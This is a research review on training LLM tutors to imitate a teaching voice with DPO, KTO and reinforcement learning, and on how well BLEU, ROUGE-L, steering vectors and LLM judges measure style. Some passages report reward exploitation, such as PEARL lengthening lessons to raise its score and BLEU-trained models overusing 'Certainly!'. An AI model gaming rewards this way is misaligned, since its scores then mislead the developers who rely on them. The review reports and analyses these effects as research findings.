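The evidence does not clearly favour either method. Models trained with DPO or KTO choose teaching moves better than those trained with SFT alone, and reinforcement learning has also produced large gains, but the studies used different models, data and scores. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison, testing its own DPO-trained tutor against one that other researchers had trained using GRPO. The DPO tutor scored higher on most measures, but it had a newer base model and could see the right answers.

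Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce the manner of individual tutors, whereas the studies below aim at good tutoring in general. A model trained for the general goal could learn to hint at the right moments without sounding like any particular tutor.

### Choosing the right move

*Pedagogical Alignment of Large Language Models* (Sonkar, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) tested whether preference training helps a model make a tutor's decisions. GPT-4 wrote conversations between a student and a tutor about biology problems. Before each message to the student, the tutor filled in three labels: an assessment of the student's answer (such as incorrect or partly correct), an action (such as giving a hint or, after several failed attempts, supplying the solution), and whether the current part of the problem was finished.

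The researchers first fine-tuned each model on 600 of these conversations. To make preference pairs, they gave GPT-4 and the fine-tuned model the same conversation and compared their labels. If any label differed, they used GPT-4's reply as the chosen one and the fine-tuned model's as the rejected one. In one case, GPT-4 encouraged the student to try again while the fine-tuned model gave the answer. The procedure assumes that GPT-4 was right in every disagreement.

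Besides DPO and KTO, Sonkar and colleagues tested identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's loss with a squared one:

IPO loss = (s(chosen) − s(rejected) − 1/(2β))²

With a β of 0.1, IPO's loss is lowest when the two log-ratios differ by 5 and rises if the gap widens further, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling. IPO should therefore suit pairs in which one source always wins, as GPT-4 does here.

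The table gives the percentage of labels that matched GPT-4's on 450 other conversations, averaged over the three kinds of label.

| Model | SFT | DPO | IPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 77 | 74 | 75 |
| Mistral 7B | 65 | 74 | 71 | 72 |
| Zephyr 7B | 23 | 73 | 72 | 75 |

These scores measure decisions but not wording. A model that labelled the fractions student's answer as incorrect and chose to give a hint would get full marks, even if its message then gave away 5/6. Only the action label directly concerns the teaching move. On Llama, its accuracy rose from 61% after SFT to 74% with DPO, 70% with IPO and 71% with KTO. Zephyr gained about 50 points, but its SFT run had evidently gone badly, so the gain is less impressive than it looks.

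The ranking of the preference methods also depends on β. The table uses β = 0.1 throughout, which suited DPO, but KTO did best at 0.9. With the best β for each method, KTO led DPO by 78.1% to 77.3% on Llama, 74.7% to 74.1% on Mistral and 75.7% to 73.4% on Zephyr. Sonkar and colleagues call KTO the top performer, but the leads on Llama and Mistral are too small to rank the two methods. They did not train a PPO model, so their results cannot show whether RLHF would have done better.

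A more useful finding is that the versions with preference training stayed accurate over long conversations. Their accuracy remained at around 75%, while that of Llama's SFT version fell from 75% in the first round to 60% by the eighth. A model that starts by asking questions and ends by giving answers has not learned a tutor's manner, which has to last for a whole lesson.

### How much preference training adds to SFT

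Some of the improvement in Sonkar and colleagues' experiment may have come from extra data. The SFT models were trained on 600 conversations, while the preference-trained models were trained on those and another 600. The researchers did not fine-tune a model on all 1,200, so they cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the rejected replies and how much came from additional examples of GPT-4's tutoring.

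Their second test suggests that SFT accounts for most of the models' tendency to hint. GPT-4 wrote a direct answer to replace the first hint in a conversation, and the researchers measured each model's perplexity on both texts. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a score of 2 means that a typical token had a probability of one half. A model that tends to hint should have a low perplexity on the hint and a high one on the answer.

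| Version | Llama: hint / answer | Mistral: hint / answer | Zephyr: hint / answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.02 / 2.04 | 2.11 / 2.06 | 2.05 / 2.09 |
| SFT | 1.77 / 2.44 | 2.06 / 5.51 | 2.09 / 13.9 |
| DPO | 1.70 / 2.45 | 1.86 / 5.49 | 1.91 / 16.44 |
| KTO | 1.74 / 2.48 | 1.90 / 5.01 | 1.97 / 16.76 |

Sonkar and colleagues say that preference training "dramatically" strengthens the tendency to guide, but most of the change in all three models came from SFT. On Mistral, KTO slightly narrowed the gap that SFT had opened. After SFT, Zephyr assigned extremely low probability to direct answers on one test, yet matched only 23% of GPT-4's labels on the other, which suggests that a model can strongly favour hints in general without giving them at the right times.

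DPO seems to achieve little without SFT. In *AFRILANGTUTOR*, Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026) trained models to teach ten African languages to English speakers. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the chosen replies, and smaller, weaker models wrote the rejected ones. The researchers scored the trained models' replies with ChrF++, which counts short sequences of characters and words shared with a reference reply. Gemma 3 12B scored 26.8 before training, 28.1 after DPO alone, 34.0 after SFT alone and 35.9 after both. Under the same conditions, Llama 3 8B scored 25.5, 25.9, 28.5 and 30.0. Belay and colleagues explain that DPO teaches preferences rather than knowledge, so a model that explains Yoruba badly has few good explanations to prefer.

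Petukhova and colleagues also used SFT followed by DPO, but they built their pairs more deliberately. They treated 5,878 wrong maths solutions written by language models as a student's work. GPT-5 wrote a good tutoring reply to each one. GPT-4.1 then made five worse versions of each reply, changing as little as possible, which gave 29,390 pairs. One version contained a factual error, one missed the student's mistake, one failed to address the underlying misunderstanding, one gave away the answer and one was less clear.

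For example, a student makes an algebra mistake in a problem about a petrol tank. The good reply opens with "Great setup!" and asks which equation results from adding 12 to both sides. The reply that gives away the answer has the same opening but works through to x = 32. The reply that misses the mistake is "Nice work! That's a clever approach." Because the first two replies share their opening, it cancels out of DPO's gradient, so a pair like this mainly trains the model to ask a question after the praise and should not also teach it a tone.

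The clarity pairs worked less well. Petukhova and colleagues found that many of the supposedly unclear replies were paraphrases about as good as the originals, so they gave these pairs half weight. From such a pair, DPO can learn only to prefer GPT-5's phrasing to GPT-4.1's.

DPO's effect on factual accuracy depended heavily on the preference pairs. GPT-5 checked 1,000 replies from each model for invented numbers and other factual errors. Qwen3-8B, the main base model, was factually correct in 13.7% of its replies before training and 59.7% after SFT. DPO on the original pairs raised this only to 60.1%. The model was still copying wrong numbers from the problem or the student's work, so the researchers made another 20,000 pairs by altering the numbers in good replies. Repeating DPO with these pairs added raised the figure to 70.1%.

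DPO did not reliably improve replies, either. The first round of DPO made replies less factual in three of the nine combinations of base model and input. The largest drop was from 84.4% to 66.7%, in a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano.

### DPO against a tutor trained with GRPO

Petukhova and colleagues compared their models with TutorRL-7B, which other researchers had trained with GRPO in conversations with simulated students, and with SocraticLM, an SFT model trained to teach by asking questions. The replies were rated by GPT-5 and by LoMTL, a much smaller model of about two billion parameters trained specifically to assess tutors. The table shows how often each evaluator gave a full "yes" on whether a reply identified the student's mistake and on whether it was actionable, meaning it gave the student something useful to do next.

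| Tutor | Factually correct | Identifies the mistake: GPT-5 / LoMTL | Actionable: GPT-5 / LoMTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.20% | 94.00% / 85.08% | 76.23% / 20.49% |
| SocraticLM | 50.20% | 4.58% / 5.42% | 64.58% / 92.08% |
| TutorRL-7B | 39.80% | 27.50% / 81.25% | 87.50% / 91.88% |
| DPO, given the conversation only | 48.40% | 53.96% / 74.75% | 72.28% / 90.59% |
| SFT, also given the solution | 59.70% | 42.63% / 68.95% | 57.89% / 81.58% |
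| DPO, also given the solution, with the extra pairs | 70.10% | 57.14% / 82.35% | 61.54% / 92.16% |

The best DPO model's replies were factually correct more often than TutorRL-7B's, by 30 percentage points, but several differences besides the training method could explain this. TutorRL-7B started from Qwen2.5-7B, an earlier model than the DPO model's Qwen3-8B. The DPO model had trained on dialogues from the same datasets as the test, while TutorRL-7B had trained through whole conversations with a simulated student. The DPO model's prompt also contained a correct solution and stated whether the student's solution was right, neither of which TutorRL-7B received.

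The comparison is fairer and much closer without this information. A DPO model that saw only the conversation led TutorRL-7B by 9 points on factual correctness. LoMTL rated TutorRL-7B as better than this model at identifying mistakes, though GPT-5 still rated it far worse. TutorRL-7B's three published replies all contain garbled text, so something may have gone wrong when the researchers ran it. Both evaluators also rated only the replies that passed the factual check, so each tutor's ratings come from a different set of conversations.

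A small human study compared the stages of training, though it did not include TutorRL-7B. Ten annotators, all students or professors, made 105 comparisons based on 35 conversations. They preferred SFT to the base model in 67.6% of cases, DPO to SFT in 35.3%, and DPO to GPT-5 in 54.3%. Annotators could also call two replies equally good or equally bad, so the 35.3% does not mean that DPO lost to SFT. Ties must have been easy to call when the student was right. In one published example, the SFT model's reply is "That's right on. Want another try?" and the DPO model's is "Nicely completed. Would you like more practice?"

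With about 35 comparisons for each pair of models, 54.3% is too close to half to show that the DPO model was better than GPT-5. The comparison may also reflect prompting more than training. Annotators most often rejected GPT-5's replies for revealing the final answer, and their instructions said that a strong reply avoids this. GPT-5 wrote the DPO model's good training examples under a prompt that told it not to reveal the answer, but the prompt for the comparison does not appear to have included that rule. A developer might therefore get much of the same teaching style by asking GPT-5 for it.

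The DPO model also did not always leave the thinking to the student. In one problem, Matt may eat two more cookies than half the number of carrot sticks he eats, and he wants five cookies. The DPO model asks a guiding question about what equation to set up, but it has already given the answer by telling the student that (x/2) + 2 equals 5.

### When the evaluators disagree

GPT-5 rated 76.23% of its own replies as actionable, while LoMTL rated only 20.49% of them as actionable. Petukhova and colleagues read the replies and found that they often contained the full solution, which left the student with nothing to do. LoMTL's assessment therefore seems more accurate, and GPT-5 may have been biased towards its own writing.

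LoMTL made the opposite error with SocraticLM. It rated 92.08% of SocraticLM's replies as actionable, but only 5.42% as clearly identifying the student's mistake. Many of these replies were generic questions. After one student explained at length how he had used the fact that Max has eight children, SocraticLM asked how many children Max has. The student could act on this by answering, but the answer would not help him find his error. A score that rewards any question will favour a model that has learned to ask questions, even if they don't help the student.

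The evaluators' ratings even differed on whether DPO helped. In the GPT-4.1-nano experiment, the share of replies giving good guidance fell after DPO from 73.20% to 46.45% in GPT-5's ratings, but rose from 80.66% to 85.50% in LoMTL's. The share of actionable replies fell from 80.11% to 38.17% in GPT-5's ratings and hardly changed in LoMTL's. Petukhova and colleagues treat LoMTL's ratings as evidence that their method works on other models.

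The published replies suggest otherwise. All three from the DPO version begin with a quoted phrase from the problem or the student, followed by a question about it. When a student had correctly calculated the takings from 23 slices of cheesecake at $4 each, the reply included a question about whether this meant 23 × $4 or 4 × 23, which are equal. The model seems to have learned a mannerism from DPO that LoMTL wrongly counted as good teaching.

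Overall, LoMTL's rankings still agreed slightly better with the human annotators than GPT-5's did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 compared with 0.44. The annotators also agreed only moderately with one another, at 0.55 on a related measure, so no evaluator could have matched all of them closely.

Two measures also ranked Belay and colleagues' language tutors differently. After SFT and DPO, Gemma scored higher than Llama on ChrF++ (35.9 to 30.0), but Llama scored higher when GPT-5.2 judged teaching quality (69.9 to 65.9). Llama's replies shared less wording with the reference replies, which is a flaw only if the aim is to reproduce them.

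### Scoring a whole lesson

Most of the DPO pairs described so far compare single replies, but a teaching move may help the student only several turns later. Reinforcement learning can score a complete lesson and credit every reply that contributed to it.

Google's LearnLM (2024), based on Gemini, is the closest of these systems to ordinary RLHF. According to Petukhova and colleagues, its developers used human preference data to train it to follow instructions about how to teach in multi-turn conversations. This requires a lot of human judgment, and following instructions is a different task from imitation. To get the fractions tutor's manner from such a model, a developer would have to describe it in the instructions, and would miss any habit nobody had noticed.

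TutorRL uses simulated students to avoid relying on human judgments. Its reward combines the simulated student's success at solving the problem with LLM judges' ratings of the teaching. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on LLM tutors, describes a trade-off between the two. Putting more weight on solving the problem led the tutor to give away more solutions, while stricter teaching requirements meant that fewer students solved the problem straight away. The weights, which the developer has to choose, therefore determine much of the teaching voice.

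Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided the reward more finely in *PEARL*. They started with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on lessons in which a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, was the tutor. During reinforcement learning, the model gave eight lessons on the same problem to the same simulated student. A reward model scored each lesson on eight qualities:

- accuracy
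- withholding the answer
- completing the lesson
- keeping explanations manageable
- guiding through questions
- prompting reflection
- adapting to the student
- emotional support

An incomplete lesson scored zero on all of them.

Chang and colleagues calculated a separate advantage for each of the eight quality scores, as GRPO does for a single score, and then averaged the advantages. Averaging the scores themselves would have let the most variable quality dominate. Suppose one lesson scores 0.9 for withholding the answer and 0.7 for emotional support, and another scores 0.1 and 0.9. Their average scores are 0.8 and 0.5, so the first lesson would win. With separate advantages, the first lesson gets +1 for withholding and −1 for support, the second gets the reverse, and they tie. But this method also makes a small difference in emotional support count as much as a large difference in withholding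 the answer.

The model updates used group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), which is like GRPO but clips the probability ratio of the tutor's whole output instead of each token's. Training included no KL penalty, so nothing in the loss kept the model close to the manner it had learned during SFT.

The model soon learned to give longer lessons, which scored better. SFT had raised the average reward-model score from 79.6 to 81.5, and reinforcement learning raised it to 88.6, but the typical lesson also grew from 6.8 rounds to 16.7. Chang and colleagues then added a small penalty for each extra turn. For example, a quality score of 0.9 would fall only to about 0.88 in a lesson ten turns longer than the shortest completed one in its group. Even so, the final model's lessons averaged 6.9 rounds, and its score was higher still, at 92.9. The penalty probably worked so well because advantages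 depend on differences within a group. If all eight lessons have the same score for a quality, only their length separates them, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the difference.

The main evaluation used Gemini 3.1 Pro to score lessons on the same eight qualities. Teachers also compared pairs of complete lessons without knowing which model had given them.

| Tutor | Withholds the answer | Guides through questions | Prompts reflection | Average of all eight | Teachers' verdict on PEARL against this tutor: win / tie / loss |
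|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 41.1 | 73.1 | 37.0 | 69.1 | 64.1% / 4.7% / 31.2% |
| PEARL | 76.5 | 77.3 | 82.6 | 84.2 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.6 | 85.5 | 80.6 | 85.7 | 38.3% / 9.2% / 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.4 | 95.4 | 57.8 | 90.4 | 38.1% / 6.1% / 55.8% |

The teachers preferred PEARL to its base model, which is good evidence that the training worked. Gemini's scores are weaker evidence, because an earlier Gemini model labelled the data used to train the reward model, so Gemini and the reward model may give high scores to the same features. The teachers also preferred GPT-5.1 to PEARL, although GPT-5.1 gave away answers much more often, so they clearly cared about more than withholding the answer.

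PEARL learned teaching moves more than a way of speaking. Its largest gains were in prompting reflection and withholding answers, while emotional support, the quality closest to tone, rose only from 90.7 to 93.3. None of the eight scores measures how closely the model's wording matches a particular tutor's. A developer could add such a score but would need a reliable way to measure the match. Chang and colleagues did not train a DPO version from the same base model, so their results do not show whether reinforcement learning was necessary.

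All of PEARL's students were simulated. Experts shown a real student's reply next to a simulated one picked out the real one 61.8% of the time, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The trained model also beat its base model with two other simulators, by 11.0 and 14.9 points. These checks make it less likely that PEARL merely exploited quirks of one simulator, but they cannot show that a simulated student learns from a hint as a child would.

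### Whether students learn more

Almost none of this work has measured student learning. Adak and colleagues examined 88 studies of LLM tutors and classified each by the strongest claim it could support about learners. Ten measured learning in real people, and only one of those tested whether the learning lasted or carried over to new material. They class Sonkar and colleagues' experiment and SocraticLM as evidence of teaching quality. They place TutorRL one level higher because its developers measured what students did next, but those students were simulated. Petukhova and colleagues say their results concern the quality of replies and do not show that students learn more.

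Fifteen of the 88 studies trained a tutor, and one of them measured human learning. In it, Chung and colleagues combined an LLM tutor with reinforcement learning in high schools for five months. Students who used this tutor did better in an unassisted final exam than students who had worked through a fixed sequence of problems. However, the reinforcement learning chose each student's next practice problem and did not train how the tutor spoke, so the result does not help to choose between DPO and RLHF for a teaching voice.

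Developers can use predictions of student learning in either kind of training. Scarlatos and colleagues, for example, used DPO with preferences based partly on a student model's prediction of how likely the student was to answer correctly after each tutor reply. A tutor trained this way might replace the fractions tutor's question with a plain explanation if the model predicted more success from it. That could teach the student better, but it would imitate the fractions tutor less faithfully.

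The other nine studies that measured learning used tutors not trained specifically for teaching, and their results were mixed. Several found that carefully structured help from an LLM improved learning. But students who used Ruffle&Riley, a tutoring system in which two LLM agents work from an editable script, were more engaged than those who read instead, but they did not learn significantly more in the short term.

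## What do BLEU and other word-overlap scores measure when the target is a voice?

Word-overlap scores measure how much wording a reply shares with one reference text, usually the one the tutor or author actually wrote. They count shared words equally, whether those words reflect the author's style, the topic or phrases anybody would use. Several of the results above depend on such scores. Jin and colleagues used them to rank DPO just ahead of KTO and ORPO on customer reviews, and the ranking of Belay and colleagues' two language tutors reversed when a judge replaced the overlap score.

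### BLEU and ROUGE-L

Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 to compare machine translations with human ones. It counts n-grams, which are runs of consecutive words, from one to four words long.

1. **Precision.** For each n, BLEU calculates the share of the reply's n-grams that also occur in the reference text.
2. **Clipping.** Each n-gram earns credit only as often as it occurs in the reference. A reply that repeats "Nearly!" six times matches one word in six.
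3. **Geometric mean.** BLEU multiplies the four precisions and takes the fourth root. If any of them is 0, so is the result, and researchers who score single sentences often add a small correction (smoothing) to avoid this.
4. **Brevity penalty.** Precision alone would favour short fragments, so BLEU lowers the score of any reply shorter than the reference.

If p₁ to p₄ are the clipped precisions, c is the length of the reply and r is the length of the reference, then

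BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

where BP is 1 if c is greater than r, and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise. For example, the fragment "What number do 2 and" matches the fractions tutor's reply perfectly at every n. But it has five words and the tutor's reply has ten, so it scores exp(−1), or 0.37.

ROUGE is a family of scores that Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004 for evaluating summaries. ROUGE-L finds the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the length of this list by the length of the reply gives precision, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives recall. Researchers usually report F1, which combines the two:

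F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In translation and summarisation, shared wording is reasonable evidence of shared content because a source text determines what the output should say. Nothing determines what a tutor should say next as closely.

### Scoring the fractions tutor

The tutor's real reply, "Nearly! What number do 2 and 3 both go into?", can serve as the reference for the two invented replies. These counts ignore case and punctuation and treat 5/6 as one word.

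| | Reply A (gives the answer away) | Reply B (asks a guiding question) |
|---|---|---|
| Single words matched | 7 of 13 | 0 of 10 |
| Pairs matched | 5 of 12 | 0 of 9 |
| Triples matched | 4 of 11 | 0 of 8 |
| Four-word runs matched | 3 of 10 | 0 of 7 |
| BLEU | 0.40 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.61 | 0 |

Both scores rank the reply that does the student's work far above Reply B, which makes the tutor's teaching move. Reply B sounds less like this tutor, so a low score for wording is fair. But anyone who used the scores to measure teaching voice would choose the wrong model.

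BLEU does badly here even as a measure of wording. "Nearly!" is the tutor's only catchphrase in reply A, yet deleting it raises the BLEU score from 0.40 to 0.42. The word matches by itself but isn't part of any matching two-, three- or four-word sequence, so including it lowers three of BLEU's four precisions. ROUGE-L, by contrast, falls from 0.61 to 0.55 when the word is deleted.

### Twenty-one real tutors

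A similar conflict between measures appears in the experiment by Lee and colleagues on 21 real tutors. They did not train a separate model for each tutor. Instead, they learned a steering vector, which is a list of numbers that the program adds to the model's internal activations as it writes:

steered activations = ordinary activations + α × δ × v

All the tutors share the vector v. Each tutor has a strength, δ, and the strengths average 1. The developer chooses the overall strength, α, after training.

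To learn v and the strengths, Lee and colleagues used a loss of the same form as DPO's:

loss = −log σ(β × [s(tutor's reply) − s(average tutor's reply)])

s(y) is the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's probability with steering to its probability without steering. The average tutor is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on all 21 tutors. It stayed frozen throughout and also served as the reference model. The experiment therefore tests DPO's training signal on a small set of added numbers, and has no RLHF version for comparison.

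The researchers compared what the model wrote with and without steering for 2,623 tutor messages in lessons held back from training. BLEU and ROUGE-L measured overlap with the tutor's real message. Cosine similarity measured closeness in a sentence embedding, which mostly reflects meaning. The researchers also gave an LLM judge, Prometheus, the lesson and the real message, and had it select the version closer in tutoring style and language. In the table, each arrow runs from the unsteered average tutor to the steered one.

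| Part of the lesson | Messages | ROUGE-L | BLEU | Cosine similarity | Judge chose the steered reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10% | 326 | 0.285 → 0.206 | 0.070 → 0.041 | 0.392 → 0.321 | 57.1% |
| Middle 80% | 1,971 | 0.165 → 0.157 | 0.019 → 0.018 | 0.385 → 0.426 | 58.7% |
| Last 10% | 326 | 0.157 → 0.121 | 0.025 → 0.017 | 0.330 → 0.349 | 56.4% |

Lee and colleagues focus on the middle of the lesson because the beginning and end are mostly greetings and farewells. In that part, steering brought replies closer to the tutor's according to cosine similarity and the judge, but slightly further away according to both overlap scores. They conclude that steering changes a reply's phrasing and structure without reproducing exact word sequences. That is plausible, but they had no human raters, so the results don't show which of the conflicting measures is right.

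The opening messages give a reason to be cautious about the judge. Cosine similarity also fell for these messages, and Lee and colleagues suggest that steering exaggerated the tutor's style in greetings that should be generic. If so, the judge preferred the exaggerated versions.

The conflict also depends on how hard the vector pushes. These are the results for all parts of the lesson together:

| Strength (α) | ROUGE-L | BLEU | Cosine similarity | Judge chose the steered reply |
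|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 0.179 | 0.026 | 0.379 | – |
| 0.3 | 0.181 | 0.027 | 0.400 | 53.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.187 | 0.028 | 0.407 | 53.9% |
| 0.7 | 0.176 | 0.026 | 0.404 | 56.2% |
| 1.0 | 0.159 | 0.021 | 0.403 | 58.2% |

At half strength, steering improves every score. Between half and full strength, the judge's approval keeps rising while both overlap scores fall below where they started. The figures for the separate parts of the lesson evidently come from full strength, since they average to the bottom row. A developer would pick 0.5 if choosing by ROUGE-L and 1.0 if choosing by the judge.

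Some of the improvement may not be specific to individual tutors. A person typed every chosen reply and a model generated every rejected one, so the shared vector could be making replies sound more like human tutors in general. The tutors' strengths also typically differed by only about a tenth, so steering pushed the replies for nearly all of them in the same direction by nearly the same amount. In the published examples, manner does change with the order of the strengths, from warm, step-by-step help to just getting the task done. Giving one tutor another tutor's strength would show how much the individual settings matter, but Lee and colleagues report no such test.

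### One reference among many good replies

One example from the study shows how little a single reference can reveal. In the lesson on the ratio 3:2, the tutor wrote "Almost, try again?" The unsteered model explained that both sides had to be divided by 3 and asked what the ratio would become. The model steered at half strength wrote "Nearly, not 1" and asked again what to divide by to get from 3 to 1. Lee and colleagues consider the steered reply much closer to the tutor's because it marks the answer as wrong and sends the student back to the same step. Neither reply shares a word with the tutor's, so both score 0 on BLEU and ROUGE-L. No reply could have matched the four-word runs that BLEU counts, since the tutor wrote only three words.

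Researchers who evaluate AI tutors now largely accept this objection. *MathTutorBench* (2025), a set of tests for maths tutors, notes that there is no single best teaching approach at each turn. According to *TutorCaseBench* (2026), the field has moved from BLEU and similar scores to criteria based on teaching. In *Opportunities and Challenges in Neural Dialog Tutoring* (2023), four annotators rated replies in language-tutoring conversations, and the automatic scores correlated poorly with their ratings.

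The same annotators found that the human tutors' replies often gave students little opportunity to learn. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses those replies as the standard of good teaching, but it matters less for imitation, where the goal is to reproduce the tutor's habits, even poor ones.

More references help because BLEU gives credit for an n-gram that occurs in any of them. Suppose the fractions tutor might equally well have written "Not quite! Can you find a number that 2 and 3 both go into?" With this as a second reference, reply B matches six of its ten words and one four-word run, and its score rises from 0 to 0.31. Reply A matches nothing new, and its score falls from 0.40 to 0.37 because BLEU bases the brevity penalty on the reference closest in length, and the new one is a word longer than reply A. The extra reference removes most of the gap between the two replies.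 However, real lessons contain only one reply by the tutor at each point, so a developer would have to ask the tutor for more or have a model invent them, which would bring in the model's own style.

Comparing against a single reference also disadvantages distinctive writing. Suppose a tutor opens corrections with "Nearly!", "Almost" or "Not quite" about equally often. A model that has learned this will usually choose a different opening from the tutor's that day and score nothing for it, while a model that sticks to common words such as "so", "we" and "the" will match a few of them in almost any reply. This may be why the average tutor did relatively well on overlap in the tests by Lee and colleagues.

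### Topic words counted as style

Reply A shares seven words with the tutor's reply, and six of them are "2 and 3 both go into". The tutor's choice of this plain phrase over "common denominator" is arguably a matter of style, but the numbers come from the problem. In one similar case from the lessons, a student had worked out 13 as the top of a fraction. The tutor confirmed it, gave 13/2 as the next step and added a reminder that the fraction line means divide. The steered model wrote "brilliant Now we have 13 / 2". This reply scores about 0.5 on ROUGE-L, but all of its matching words are in "now we have 13/2", which most tutors might write at that point.

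The problem is worse for novelists. Pang (2019), in *The Daunting Task of Real-World Textual Style Transfer Auto-Evaluation*, points out that a sentence containing the name "Oliver" probably comes from Dickens, although the name isn't part of Dickens's style. Someone modernising the sentence "Oliver deemed the gathering in York a great success" should keep "Oliver" and change "deemed". A model that has learned the difference between two collections of books may instead change "Oliver" to "Karl" and "York" to "LA". An imitation of Dickens could also raise its word overlap with *Oliver Twist* by mentioning Oliver more often.

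*Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them* (Jangra and de Wynter, 2026) provides the broadest evidence that string comparisons track copied or altered content more closely than style. Models rewrote texts in ten languages to match the style of a sample, and three people rated each rewrite. The researchers tested simpler relatives of BLEU, but not BLEU itself. Verbatim overlap with the style sample had a correlation of only 0.03 with ratings of style, but 0.55 with ratings of leakage, meaning unwanted content carried over from the sample. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into another, had a correlation of 0.06 with style and 0.41 with factual errors.

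### Credit for copying

Style-transfer researchers often score a rewrite against both the original text and a human rewrite, and an unchanged original does well on both. Pang collected results for systems that turned positive restaurant reviews negative and the reverse. The best system's BLEU score against human rewrites was 0.225. The unchanged originals scored 0.314, although a classifier found the intended sentiment in only 2.4% of them. The human rewriters had presumably changed only a few words, so their versions still shared most of their wording with the originals.

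Puzikov, Simoes and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Evaluation of Supervision Signals for Style Transfer Models*, found the same on two sets of reviews. On Amazon reviews, unchanged text had a BLEU score of 0.384, while the best system scored 0.309. On restaurant reviews, a system that looked up an existing sentence with the right sentiment scored 93.8% on the sentiment classifier but only 0.004 on BLEU. The low BLEU score was partly justified, because the retrieved sentence often said something different. But the systems that changed the sentiment most successfully also tended to have the lowest BLEU scores, and Puzikov and colleagues concluded that overlap with a single reference is an inadequate measure of style transfer.

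The objection to overlap scores applies beyond sentiment, which is a poor stand-in for style because turning a good review into a bad one changes what it says. *Mind the Style Gap* (2025) explains that a similarity score between the original and the rewrite cannot distinguish a change of style from a mistake about content, so it falls as the style changes more. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) found that BLEU generally agreed poorly with human judgments even on the narrower question of whether the meaning had survived, while ROUGE agreed moderately well.

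Researchers can also raise the scores deliberately. In *Style Transfer for Texts* (2019), replacing part of a system's output with duplicated sentences that happened to overlap with the originals improved BLEU and raised the classifier's accuracy to 100%. *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (2024) reports that trivial replies such as "Hello" can inflate automatic scores for tutors.

A model asked to write something new in an author's style risks copying from the author's samples. Gemini 3 Pro did this on a large scale when it imitated Amazon reviewers. People reuse their own phrases, so a sentence copied from an old review may well overlap with a new one by the same person and raise the score. A reader can't tell from the score whether the model has learned to write such sentences or has only copied one.

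### Where overlap scores are useful

Despite these faults, overlap scores take little compute and give the same result every time for the same texts, provided that researchers divide the text into words and apply smoothing in the same way. An LLM judge may give a different answer after an update. A sharp fall in an overlap score can also indicate that the writing has become worse. When DPO sharply lowered Jin and colleagues' overlap score on scientific abstracts, the abstracts had become much worse.

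The scores also carry some information about authorship, because people recognise a writer partly by function words and favourite phrases. Jangra and colleagues include BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR among the measures they test for matching a text to a style sample. Jangra and de Wynter extracted much more of this information by calibrating the scores. For each language, they used human ratings to train a small model that predicts a rating from a score. On a scale where 0 means always guessing the average rating and 1 means doing as well as a single annotator, calibrated verbatim overlap reached 0.43 for style, and no LLM judge did better by itself.

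Calibration helps partly because the correlation between a score and style ratings can be positive in one language and negative in another. LaBSE, a multilingual measure of meaning, correlated positively with style ratings in most languages but strongly negatively in Frisian and Japanese. A tutoring company could calibrate ROUGE-L in this way, but it would first need people to rate many replies for how much they sound like the tutor, and the result might not apply to another tutor.

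In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) make a bolder case for BLEU. They took about 900 conversations in which users had chosen the better of two chatbot replies, and had other language models write reference answers. With five references for each prompt, users had preferred the reply with the higher BLEU score 74.2% of the time. An eight-billion-parameter reward model agreed with users 76.7% of the time, and picking the longer reply agreed 65.1% of the time. BLEU needed good references, and its agreement dropped to 60.9% with a single reference from a very small model.

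BLEU also worked as a reward for GRPO. A Qwen2.5-7B model trained this way averaged 44.6 on four benchmarks of general helpfulness, compared with 45.9 when the reward model supplied the scores and 40.0 after SFT. Calculating BLEU was up to 48 times faster than running the reward model. Users in these tests wanted correct, well-formatted answers, and a strong model's answer is a good guide to both. The results are therefore good evidence that BLEU measures general quality, but they do not test whether it captures a personal voice.

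The same experiment is less encouraging on voice. After training with BLEU, the 7B model opened 27.1% of its replies with "Certainly!" and a 3B model opened 51.6% with it, though the word appeared in fewer than 1% of the reference answers. Chang, Kim and colleagues think that GRPO amplified a tendency already present in Qwen. Training with the reward model was no better, as those models opened 35.2% and 70.6% of their replies with "Sure!" One opening word hardly changes the BLEU score of a 200-word reply, but a reader who knows the author would notice it at once.

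## Do style embeddings and LLM judges agree with human readers?

Style embeddings and LLM judges agree only weakly with human readers about style, and agreement is weakest when a language model wrote both texts, the comparison that matters for DPO and RLHF. Unlike BLEU and ROUGE, they can score a reply highly even if it doesn't repeat the words of a reference text. But the embeddings partly measure topic, and in the largest study some of the most capable judges matched readers' ratings of style little better than chance.

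### How researchers train style embeddings

A style embedding converts a text into a list of numbers, and researchers compare two texts by the cosine similarity of their lists. Three embeddings appear repeatedly in this research, and they differ in which texts they are trained to give similar lists.

*Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues, 2021) introduced LUAR, which later supplied the reward for the ASTRAPOP experiments on Reddit users. According to *Layered Insights* (2025), LUAR processes a collection of texts with a small pre-trained language model, and further layers combine the results into one vector. Training moves the vectors of two collections closer together if the same person wrote both, and further apart if different people did. Usernames serve as the labels, so the training data doesn't need descriptions of each person's style.

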